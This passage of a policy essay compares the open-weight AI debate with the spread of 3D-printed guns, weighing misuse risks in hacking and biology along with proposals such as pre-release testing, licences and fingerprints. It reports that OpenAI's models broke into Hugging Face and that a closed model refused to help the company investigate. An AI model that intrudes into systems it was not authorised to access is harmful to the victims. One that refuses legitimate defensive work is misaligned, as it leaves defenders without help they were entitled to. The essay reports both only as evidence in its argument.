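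Unlike the argument from availability, this position can still hold if the files or the models turn out to matter. Its weak point is that it assumes the good uses can counter the bad ones. That assumption works best for hacking. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face investigate, and the company said it detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. The attacking models were also closed. The companies behind Nvidia's letter can fairly say that keeping weights secret did not prevent that attack and that refusals hindered the defender.

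The same reasoning is much weaker when applied to biology. Owning a model won't protect anyone from a virus that a neighbour has released. In a statement Anthropic published the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years. Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this dispute. Nvidia has one on the other side, because it sells chips to people who run open models.

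Amodei opposes a ban on open models, saying that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants governments to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Lee goes further and proposes national licences for using powerful models, fingerprints that trace a model to its developer, and an international treaty. Licences would be hard to enforce against someone with a downloaded copy, and retraining might remove a fingerprint. Controls before release look more practical, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Regulators could restrict a model through the company that trained it, as they could restrict gun kits through makers such as Polymer80, but only until the company publishes the weights.

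Gun-rights writers answer that a licensing system gives control to governments and a few large companies, which may be more dangerous than criminals. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* replies that the alternative to unrestricted release is regulation by elected governments, not authoritarian rule. It also rejects the comparison with open-source software, arguing that such software improves because many people find its bugs, but that more users don't fix deliberate misuse, which is the worry about AI. That argument is right about misuse, but it doesn't address Hugging Face's complaint that the defender needed the tool.

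As a compromise, Z.ai gave selected security firms access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights. That is enough time to fix some software, but far too little to prepare for biological threats.

### What the quiet first decade teaches

Printed guns were rare in police records for most of a decade and then spread quickly. Everytown says the spread is accelerating as printing becomes cheaper and better. People who fear AI misuse conclude that a few calm years are weak evidence of safety. Others can answer that even after this growth, printed guns were around 1% of the crime guns police recovered in American cities, and nobody has used one to kill a hundred people.

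Both are right about guns, but the history doesn't support a general rule that a quiet period after publication is followed by a rise in misuse. *The Anarchist Cookbook* has been on sale for more than fifty years without a comparable rise. Printed guns spread because designs, printers and online help all improved. The growth was mostly in possession, and far more people had a motive to own a gun than to kill someone.

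Cyberattacks fit that pattern well. British officials reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September 2026, almost four years after chatbots became publicly available. The weights of Kimi K3 had come out in late July, and those of GLM-5.3 about a month later. The timing suggests that these releases may have contributed, but attackers were also using resold access to closed models, so the rise can't be attributed to the open releases alone.

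For bombs, AI has so far removed none of the main obstacles, and the history of gun files gives no strong reason to expect a sudden rise in bombings. For biological weapons, the sign to watch for is novices starting to succeed in laboratories, which would be the equivalent of the FGC-9. A count of past attacks would not show this change until later.

The history of printed guns is also relevant to Alexander's hope that governments will react in time. Seizures of printed guns rose sharply from 2021, but New York's printer law didn't come until 2026. That delay was tolerable for a weapon that kills a few people at a time. If open models stay four to six months behind the best closed ones, they would catch up with at least ten generations of closed models in five years.
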